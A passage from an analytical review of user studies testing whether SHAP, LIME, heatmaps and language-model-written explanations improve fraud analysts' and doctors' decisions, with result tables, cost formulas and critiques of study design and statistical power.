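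Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this with artificial data. They drew curves, each containing a peak or a valley that determined its class, among random bumps of about the same size. A highlight marked the part of each curve that a simulated AI had supposedly used. For one group of participants, the highlight covered the right stretch exactly. For three other groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85, 70 or 55 per cent, without changing its general look. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the 200 participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

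| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop in accuracy between 100 and 70 per cent overlap was too large to put down to chance. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, with an interval running from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Baer and colleagues see a threshold somewhere above 70 per cent, because moving the highlight further did not reduce accuracy any more. But people with 70 per cent overlap were already close to the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

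This is good evidence that large errors in an explanation can stop people from learning how a model behaves. It is also evidence that faithfulness alone isn't enough. Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80 per cent of the predictions right, and 11 of those 23 could not correctly say what the AI was detecting. People's own impressions were a poor guide to how well they understood the AI. In the group with the least accurate highlights, 37 per cent said they understood how it worked, although the group as a whole did barely better than guessing.

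Nobody knows where SHAP or LIME would fall on this scale, since a highlight's overlap cannot be converted into a deletion score. The participants had no knowledge of their own to draw on, whereas a fraud analyst might notice that an explanation made no sense and ignore it. The study also had no group without highlights, so it is unclear whether misplaced highlights misled people or merely failed to help them.

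A similar experiment with domain experts could distinguish the possible reasons for a missing correlation between faithfulness and usefulness. The researchers would need a model small enough to compute its behaviour exactly. One group of experts would see SHAP scores, and another would see only the prediction. A third would see a direct answer to the question their decision depends on, such as what the model would output if a doubtful entry were wrong. The researchers would corrupt both kinds of explanation by known amounts, for example by swapping the labels on some of the bars in a chart, so that the chart looks the same as before.

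| Possible reason for the missing correlation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The usual metrics measure faithfulness badly | Decisions get worse with more corruption, but the metrics do not predict by how much |
| Existing methods are too similar | Small amounts of corruption make no visible difference, but large amounts do |
| The scores answer the wrong question | Exact SHAP scores do not help, but exact direct answers do |
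| Faithfulness does not matter for this task | Corrupting either kind of explanation makes no difference |

The experiment would also have to include cases where the model is wrong, and count the experts' errors on those cases separately. In Baer and colleagues' study, the simulated AI was always right, so participants never had to decide whether to overrule it. A fraud analyst has to make that decision in every case she reviews. An explanation that helps her predict the model's output may not help her notice when that output is wrong.

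## Whether feature scores improve experts' decisions

If a fraud analyst decides better with a risk score and a SHAP chart than with the transaction data alone, the score may account for all of the improvement. A bank that already has the model wants to know what the chart adds, so researchers have to measure decisions in three conditions: with the data alone, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction and its explanation. Suppose accuracy is 70 per cent in the first condition, 80 per cent in the second and 81 per cent in the third. The prediction then adds ten points and the explanation adds one. Researchers who left out the prediction-only condition would report an 11-point gain for "explainable AI".

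Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included reviews without an explanation, but few of their participants were professional fraud analysts. Two earlier experiments, which also involved researchers at Feedzai, had only professionals as participants.

### The same three fraud analysts, tested twice

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three fraud analysts who already used the software being tested. The analysts reviewed a sample of 1,300 real payments to an online retailer, which the researchers chose so that half were fraudulent. All had mid-range risk scores, because the retailer's system sends people only the cases the model is unsure about.

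The analysts reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data only and 200 with the data and the model's score. They then reviewed 300 with each of three explanation methods: LIME, the tree version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, which scores the features along a case's path through each decision tree. Every explanation listed the six features with the largest scores, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. All three methods used the same layout, so presentation could not favor any of them.

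| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

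The analysts were about 15 seconds faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to roughly chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score helped little because all these payments lay close to the model's decision threshold. Accuracy recovered by 5 to 9 points when the analysts also saw an explanation.

The paper's abstract presents that recovery as an improvement, but none of the three differences from the score alone was statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats every review as independent gives a gain from SHAP of between zero and about 18 points. This possible gain was worth following up, but the analysts also saw the explanations last, when they had had the most practice with the score.

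LIME's explanations varied much less than those from SHAP or TreeInterpreter. They used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90 per cent of them. The analysts were less inclined to say that LIME sped up their decisions, but they were about as accurate with it as with the other two methods.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), because they thought the first version differed too much from the analysts' real work. They used the same three analysts and new payments, kept the fraud rate at its natural 15 per cent, and let the analysts send a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. Each condition had 500 payments. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing features picked at random and the other listing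 irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The biggest change was in how they measured a good decision. Accuracy counts a declined sale of $10 and an approved fraud of $1,000 as one error each, and a retailer cares much more about the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that an analyst's mistakes lose, which they call percent dollar regret. With their estimates of the costs, it comes to

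$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,D+3\,F}{4\,L}$$

where $D$ is the value of the legitimate payments she declines, $F$ the value of the fraudulent payments she approves, and $L$ the value of all the legitimate payments. A legitimate sale counts for four times its value because the customer will probably buy again. Declining one costs only 0.8 of its value because half of these customers pay some other way and most come back later. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, since the retailer loses the goods, refunds the card's owner and may attract more fraud.

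Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent. If she approves everything, she is right 85 per cent of the time and her regret is 45/340, or 13.2 per cent. If she instead declines ten legitimate payments and approves eight fraudulent ones, she is right less often, 82 per cent of the time, but her regret falls to 32/340, or 9.4 per cent.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Sent to a senior | Average time |
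|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

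The score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from asking for fewer second opinions, which the researchers counted as ten minutes each. The score also raised accuracy by 6 points but did not clearly reduce regret, because the analysts caught no more fraud with it.

The explanations did not reliably improve on the score alone by any measure of correctness. The analysts took 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. They did about as well with random features as with real explanations, although they felt more confident with the real ones. They saw SHAP first and the random features last, so they may have spent some of the extra time with SHAP getting used to the charts.

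The 2021 experiment and the later one by Amarasinghe and colleagues agree fairly well on what LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter add to a score, since neither found a reliable gain in correct decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless call their result "a drastically different conclusion" from the 2021 one. They say the earlier paper found that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but its results table shows no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone.

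The effect of the score did reverse, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in 2021 to raising it by 6 in 2024. The difference in fraud rates between the samples may be part of the reason. In 2021 the analysts approved about three quarters of the payments although half were fraudulent, as people might if they were used to a fraud rate of 15 per cent. An analyst who approves more payments will look worse in a sample that is half fraud and better in one that is mostly legitimate, even if she is no better at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

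The 2024 experiment was larger but still couldn't detect small effects. By the same rough calculation as before, the effect of SHAP on accuracy could be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of between 4 and 5. The figures for fraud caught are even less certain, because each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments. Analysts caught 49 per cent of these with the score and 38 per cent with SHAP. That drop would be alarming if it were real, but the effect could be anything from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 5. All these results come from three analysts, who were the only people available who did this job on this system. The results are therefore relevant to that retailer, but analysts elsewhere may use the charts differently.

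### Doctors given advice with and without reasons

In 2018 Scott Lundberg and others gave five anaesthetists recorded data from operations and asked them to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But they never saw the predictions without the explanations, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the whole system helped, but it can't separate the effect of SHAP from the effect of the predictions.

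Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, did separate the two. They showed 86 intensive-care doctors 12 test cases each, from a pool of 24, of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose a dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases came with patient data only, some with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, some with doses recommended by an AI system, and some with the AI's doses and an explanation.

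The explanation was a list of five features, but the researchers did not use SHAP or LIME to produce it. The AI system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The five features were those on which the patient was closest to the group's average. The list therefore partly explained why the patient belonged in the group, but not why that group should get that dose.

Adding an explanation to the AI's recommended doses had no visible further influence on what doctors prescribed. For the same patients, doctors who saw the recommended doses differed from doctors who saw only the data by an average of 90 millilitres of fluid an hour. Doctors who also saw the explanation differed from the data-only group by 85. For the vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation.

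This shows how much the explanations persuaded doctors but not whether they helped, because nobody knows the right doses for these patients. The average shift might have been the same if the explanations had led doctors to follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were don't settle the question either, since they didn't correlate with how closely the doctors followed the accompanying recommendations.

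A study of survival estimates also measured influence. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, gave 32 physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients and asked them to imagine a shortage of intensive-care beds. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival, saw an estimate from what they believed was one of two AI systems, and then gave a final estimate. One system showed a chart of influential factors and the other did not. The researchers calculated the weight each physician gave to the advice:

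$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{advice}}$$

If a physician starts at 60 per cent, sees advice of 30 per cent and settles on 50 per cent, she has moved 10 of the 30 points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In 30 per cent of cases, the physicians didn't change their estimates.

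Both systems in fact gave the same estimates, and the researchers had generated the values in the chart at random. The experiment therefore does not test whether a real explanation helps, but it does suggest that doctors don't follow advice more just because it comes with an official-looking chart. But months later, the physicians who remembered the two systems gave the one with the chart a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the other a 4, so a hospital that judged the systems by such a survey would have preferred the one with random values.

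Doctors need an explanation most when the advice is dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a screen showing an AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra looking was at the recommendation. Their glances at each explanation rose only from 75 to 94 on average, which could be chance with so few doctors. The explanations were also identical for the safe and unsafe advice on each patient, so studying them would have given a doctor little warning. Because every doctor saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected unsafe advice as often without the explanations.

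### Brain scans with a known answer

A study of brain tumours comes closer to measuring usefulness, because laboratory tests had established the correct answers. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons and neurosurgical trainees in Canada to classify the tumours in 25 MRI scans as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For each scan, the doctors gave an answer, which they could change after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction.

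The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5 per cent on their own, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and the heatmap. Only the gain from the prediction was statistically significant. The model alone was right on 88 per cent of these scans, about the same as the doctors with its help.

Jin and colleagues used SmoothGrad to make the heatmaps because it did best of 16 methods on their test of faithfulness. A developer who chose a method by that test would have gained almost nothing from it. SmoothGrad is a feature attribution method like SHAP and LIME, but it uses the model's gradients to score every point in the image.

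The paper also records how often the doctors were right when the model was right and when it was wrong. From those counts, one can see where the gain came from:

| | Doctors' errors when the model was right (670 decisions) | Doctors' errors when the model was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 94 | 39 |
| With the prediction | 58 | 47 |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 54 | 46 |

Seeing the prediction led doctors to correct 36 of their own mistakes and adopt eight of the model's. That is a net benefit with a model this accurate, but a useful explanation should increase it by helping doctors catch the model's errors. The heatmaps hardly helped with this. Doctors were wrong in 47 of the 89 decisions where the model had misled them or agreed with their mistake, and in 46 after seeing the heatmap. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the heatmaps' content, which shows the areas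 the model relied on but gives no reason or clinical feature that a doctor could check.

This is one of the more precise null results. After seeing the heatmap, doctors changed only 13 of 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. If the decisions are treated as independent, a benefit of more than about 2 percentage points would be surprising. However, the doctors always saw the heatmap last, after answering twice. People don't like to change their minds a second time within a minute or two, and a heatmap shown with the prediction might have had more effect. The model was also wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so the results most relevant to overreliance depend on three patients.

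### Recent tests of other kinds of explanation

Newer studies mostly test explanations based on similar cases or written reasons instead of feature scores. They do not test SHAP or LIME, but they make the same comparison and help show whether the problem is limited to those two methods.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. The model's explanations matched parts of the image to parts of training scans, such as those of a 30-week fetus. The participants' average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation.

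The last improvement was not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real one. Given the reported spread between participants, the explanations could have reduced the error by up to six or seven days, nearly as much as the prediction did, or increased it by about four. The researchers also analysed the two stages as if different people had taken part in each, although the same ten did both. Comparing each participant's results across the two stages would probably have given a more precise answer.

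The effect also varied widely between participants. One agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, while another went from 97 to 69 per cent. Some participants got worse. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved, which conflicts with the finding on intensive-care doctors and makes it hard to dismiss experts' opinions altogether. But nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Sonographers also normally estimate age from measurements rather than by eye, so they may have relied on the model more than usual.

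The largest of these experiments appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes giving 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions each and asking for up to three possible diagnoses. One group saw only a model's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023. The model's first diagnosis was right in about 79 per cent of cases.

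The task was hard, and without the model the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5 per cent of cases. With the model's help, that figure rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Physicians who saw only the prediction gained the most, 25.8 points. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), those with written explanations gained 17.7 points, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

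The preprint estimates a gain of between 17 and 35 points from the prediction alone. If the estimate for written explanations is about as precise, the effect of adding them could be anywhere from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 5. The one apparent benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence corresponded better to whether they were right. This could help in practice if doctors who know they are unsure refer the patient to a dermatologist.

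Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the model's errors. That may be true, but the physicians were right 11.5 per cent of the time by themselves, so they had little accuracy to lose when the model was wrong. The conclusion would be more convincing if it came from a task that they could do fairly well unaided.

In a second experiment in the same paper, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The results on overreliance were clearer, with people following the model more when its prediction came with a written explanation, whether or not the prediction was correct. When the model was right, seeing its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and seeing it with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation added.

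The written explanations looked best on average because the model was right on ten of every 12 images. But if the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the bare prediction with any model that was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4V was explaining another model's diagnosis, and when that diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still found features of the photograph that seemed to fit. In one case the diagnostic model had called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's text wrongly listed the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma, including a supposed mismatch between its two halves.

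Some results are more encouraging. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report more accurate diagnoses with explanations modelled on a dermatologist's own reasoning. A related paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations that combine text with marked regions of the image. It found that dermatologists trusted the system and their own diagnoses more than they did with conventional AI, though higher trust, unlike higher accuracy, isn't a benefit in itself.

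Nicolson and colleagues also cite work by Gaube and others on chest X-rays, in which explanations helped doctors who were not specialists at reading X-rays but did not significantly help those who were. This may be because specialists can often already see what an explanation would show. In another experiment they cite, clinicians who saw an explanation chose worse treatments when the model recommended the wrong antidepressant.

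### How much benefit the experiments could have missed

Most of these experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit, so they don't show that explanations never help. Even a modest benefit can be worth having. If a chart raised the fraud analysts' accuracy from 82 to 84 per cent, the retailer's errors would fall by about a ninth. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain, researchers would need roughly 5,500 reviews with the chart and as many without, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues had 500.

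Pooling many small studies would help if they all compared people given a model's predictions and explanations with people given only its predictions. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard, and it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and doctors are right 80 per cent of the time when they see its predictions and 85 per cent when they also see its explanations. The explanations help, but the doctors still do worse than the model alone.

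The artificial conditions could bias the results in either direction. No patient or customer suffered if a participant was careless, and an intensive-care doctor reading a written case can't give fluid and see how the patient responds. The fraud analysts told the researchers that they missed the feedback they get at work. An analyst who finds out every week which payments were fraudulent might learn when a SHAP chart is a warning sign, or might learn to ignore it. A few hundred reviews without feedback mostly show how people use an explanation when it is new to them.

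A company could run a much larger test on its live system by showing analysts the chart for a random half of cases. The retailer's data covered about 231,000 payments over eight weeks, and nearly 15 per cent of them went to analysts for review. At that rate, the 11,000 reviews needed to detect a gain of 2 points would take less than three weeks.

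## What experts find missing in the scores, and attempts to supply it

Experts often like feature scores, even though the scores have not reliably improved their decisions. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict a sudden worsening of heart failure. Everyone saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactual explanations, and a short rule that mentioned only two of the values. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first.

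Participants liked the chart mainly because they could understand it quickly. Ten also said it agreed with their own judgement. One cardiologist, for example, had expected NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. This agreement makes the chart plausible, but it is weak evidence that the model is good. The model had learned from only 173 sets of blood results, and Haas and colleagues consider it unfit for clinical use. Even so, 11 participants spoke positively about the chart's effect on their trust in the predictions.

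Participants also described what the chart lacked. A nurse wanted to see normal ranges. One cardiologist wanted trends, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value. Another said that a risk of 83 per cent meant little by itself, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

The counterfactual table appealed to people who wanted to explore what-ifs, but six participants had trouble interpreting it, typically because they read its three scenarios as one patient at three points in time. A cardiologist warned that one of the sodium levels would be fatal, and that a doctor might take another scenario as a reason to give a blood transfusion. Eight participants wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing SHAP by default and the counterfactuals on a click.

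In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference among 39 nurses and physicians at two American medical centres. Their model predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They computed feature attributions with Integrated Gradients, a relative of SHAP that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a typical patient to the patient whose risk is being explained. For each of five synthetic patients, participants listed the five features they thought most important, and could revise the list after each explanation. They also rated, from −2 to +2, how much they agreed with statements about the explanation.

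| Explanation | "Increased my trust in the model" | "Increased my understanding of the model" | "I understood the explanation" | Average changes to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The attributions did best in every column but led the ratings by only about a fifth of a point. Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important features.

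Brown and colleagues infer that explanations can improve decisions by drawing attention to important features. But the changed lists show only that the explanations had an influence, whether good or bad. The attributions also had an advantage in this test because they included every feature in the other two explanations and usually more. And since every patient was at high risk and the model correctly predicted this each time, participants never had to notice a mistake by the model.

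These results measure clinicians' preferences, which can be a poor guide to benefit. The Vienna physicians, for example, trusted a chart of random values.

### How people misread the charts

Seven of the 15 people in the heart-failure interviews were unsure what some part of the SHAP chart meant, such as its axis or units. The interviewers could clear this up with a brief explanation, but a doctor on a night shift may have nobody to ask.

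A more serious misunderstanding would be to think that a SHAP chart shows how accurate the model is. Nine participants responded positively when interviewers asked what the chart conveyed about accuracy. But SHAP scores add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong. An absurd feature at the top of the chart can be a warning, but even a sensible-looking chart does not show how often the model is right.

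Training in machine learning doesn't prevent such mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which people can read directly. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. This made the predictions jump at that age, but only four participants questioned it. One saw the jump, wasn't sure of the reason, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

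Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave them a tutorial to consult. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the score axis meant in a chart explaining a single prediction. More than half did not understand it at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, but SHAP users made more mistakes in a separate test of reading the charts. Doctors with less technical training are unlikely to do better without help.

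Experts can also understand a chart but be unable to use it because they don't know its features. Thirteen clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy looked at a SHAP display for a planned tool to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, in people with lung cancer. The features were measurements of organs, muscles and fat from scans. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with them and five were familiar with some, but several knew little more than the names. Only two, both specialists in nuclear medicine, thought they could use the display to judge whether the tool was right, while ten said they could not. The display was therefore least useful to the doctors who would have to treat the patients and explain the reasons to them.

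### Whether readers respond to content or format

When experts prefer a SHAP chart, they may like its information or just its design. The heart-failure interviews don't show which, because SHAP was shown as coloured bars, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and the rule as text. One cardiologist said that visual displays work better than text in everyday practice. Counterfactuals might have been more popular as a chart.

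In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, about half of the participants saw charts with the same design but with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the underlying model than the others, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. But they rated the explanations as about equally reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and were about as willing to deploy the model.

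Changing how an explanation is presented may make people like it better without their noticing whether its content is correct.

### Choosing features that people understand

Most of the clinicians who saw the cachexia display needed different features, so better presentation would not have helped them. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) chose a model's features partly by how well people understood them. It used two public datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about predicting from a health check whether someone smokes. Fifty-four volunteers rated how well they understood the features. For each dataset, the researchers took the ten most informative features, kept the five that the volunteers understood best, and compared models trained on those with models trained on the five most informative features.

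The more understandable models were almost as accurate. In four comparisons, the largest loss was 1.5 percentage points, and one model improved slightly. In the smoking data, waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes.

The advantage of this remedy over rewriting the explanation afterwards is that the familiar features are the model's actual inputs, so the SHAP scores can be easier to understand without being any less faithful. The drawback is lower accuracy, which a developer can measure before deciding whether to use the remedy.

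But the ratings need to come from the people who will read the explanations. If those people are doctors, they will have no trouble with liver enzymes. The volunteers found hearing in the left ear the hardest feature in the medical dataset, which Rossberg and colleagues attribute to its unfamiliar measurement scale. A short description might have made the feature clear enough to keep. Some tools also have no familiar features to use instead. For example, a tool that looks for cachexia before its symptoms appear may need measurements that most doctors never use.

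A second paper, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), tested the explanations with people recruited online. The same template turned the SHAP scores of both kinds of model into sentences, so the explanations differed mainly in content. When participants compared two explanations directly, they chose the one with more understandable features more often than chance. When they rated explanations individually, those with more understandable features scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Side-by-side comparison can reveal small differences, but an expert at work usually sees only one explanation. Neither test measured whether people could use the explanations to do anything.

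Explanations can also be obscure because of how developers encode the data. Software often splits a category such as contract type into several yes/no columns, and SHAP then scores each column separately. So the template in the first paper produced sentences saying that a customer's contract was not "Month-to-month", when the reader would rather know which contract the customer has. Rossberg and colleagues think that merging the columns would make the text clearer but less faithful.

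That loss can be small. If three contract columns have scores of −0.10, −0.05 and +0.02, the developer can replace them with a single score of −0.13, and the chart still adds up to the same prediction. The chart no longer shows how the model used each column, but few customers or managers need to know that. A better option is to treat contract type as a single feature when computing the Shapley values. This also avoids running the model on a customer who has two contracts at once.

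### Normal ranges, trends and plain units

The normal ranges the nurse asked for are easy to add to a chart, but they can make the scores look wrong. Suppose a linear model is trained on heart-failure patients whose average creatinine is 1.8, and it predicts higher risk as creatinine rises. The laboratory's upper limit of normal is 1.2, and a patient's creatinine is 1.5. SHAP compares her with the average patient in the background distribution, so her creatinine gets a negative score. The chart then shows an abnormally high value next to a bar that points towards lower risk.

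Both facts are correct, but they have different reference points. The developer could show the background average as well as the normal range, or use healthy people as the background distribution. The second option would not change the prediction, but it would make the creatinine score positive, and the chart would show why the patient's risk differs from a healthy person's.

Trends raise a different problem, because the heart-failure model had learned from individual blood tests and had no information about how a patient's values changed over time. A trend line next to the SHAP bars would give a cardiologist useful information, but she might assume that the model had used it. The developer should either retrain the model with trends or tell her that the prediction doesn't use them.

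SHAP scores for classification models are often in log-odds, which have no fixed equivalent in percentage points. A score of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which would raise a risk of 10 per cent to 18 per cent, but a risk of 50 per cent to 67 per cent. If a developer converts each score separately, the results generally won't add up to the change in risk. It is better to compute the SHAP scores directly from the model's probabilities.

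An explanation can be much clearer when it uses units the expert already knows. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of SHAP to software that recommends the pressure and speed of a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. When a recommendation changes, the method divides the change among its causes. In one example, the software lowers the pressure from 125 to 122 bar. Permission to make a slightly coarser product accounts for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, and coarser ore for an increase of about 0.5 bar. An engineer who knows the unit and the previous setting can follow this without understanding Shapley values.

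### Explanations in words

Darm and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to turn such scores into text and asked two process engineers and a specialist in the machine for informal feedback. The three found the explanations helpful but consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section on what the values meant.

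Darm and colleagues then removed the raw SHAP values, rounded the numbers and put a one-sentence summary at the top. In their revised example, this sentence gives both the recommendation and the main reason for it. That is a sensible compromise, because they expect operators to check each recommendation before acting on it, and an operator who reads only the new pressure setting has nothing to check it against.

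ContextualSHAP, a software package that sends SHAP scores and charts to one of OpenAI's GPT models, takes a similar approach. A developer can supply clearer feature names, descriptions and background information, and choose the language and whether the reader is an expert. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Five laypeople and two doctors rated three kinds of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5:

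| Readers | SHAP chart only | Chart and generic text | Chart and text with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The laypeople said they benefited more from the text, but even with context their average rating was only a little above the midpoint. The doctors wanted the text to be concise.

One of the five questions was about combining text and pictures, so it did not apply to the chart alone. On the other four, the doctors' averages were 3.25 for the chart alone, 4.0 with text and 4.25 with text and context. The laypeople's were 1.55, 2.5 and 3.2. For both groups, adding text made a bigger difference than adding context to it. There were only two doctors, so their 0.25-point gain from context amounts to two answers out of eight being one point higher. This is hardly enough to say that context helps doctors, and the questions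 were only about whether readers felt that they understood.

### When the added knowledge is not the model's

The text with context for one liver patient has a problem that such ratings would not reveal. It correctly states that the patient's level of GGT, a liver enzyme, added 0.20 to the prediction, then says that the level may indicate liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". But the model, which had learned to distinguish blood donors from people with hepatitis C and its complications, had no data on drinking.

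High GGT can be a sign of heavy drinking, so a doctor may find the remark sensible. She may also conclude that the software has found evidence of a drinking problem, when its only evidence was an enzyme level she could already see in the patient's record. The remark makes the explanation more plausible but gives her a less accurate idea of what the model did.

Other additions are harder to spot. The language model writes that another enzyme, ALT, lowered the prediction slightly, and suggests that the patient's level might be in a safer range. The SHAP score shows that ALT lowered the prediction but not why, so the language model added the medical reason itself. There could be another reason. For example, the predictive model might respond to this ALT level differently when other enzymes are high.

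It helps to distinguish statements about the model from statements about medicine, and to watch for sentences that combine them:

| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The patient's GGT level added 0.20 to the prediction." | Compare it with the SHAP score |
| "High GGT can be a sign of heavy drinking." | Consult the medical evidence |
| "The model predicts a higher risk because high GGT is a sign of heavy drinking." | Neither check is enough, because it attributes medical reasoning to the model |

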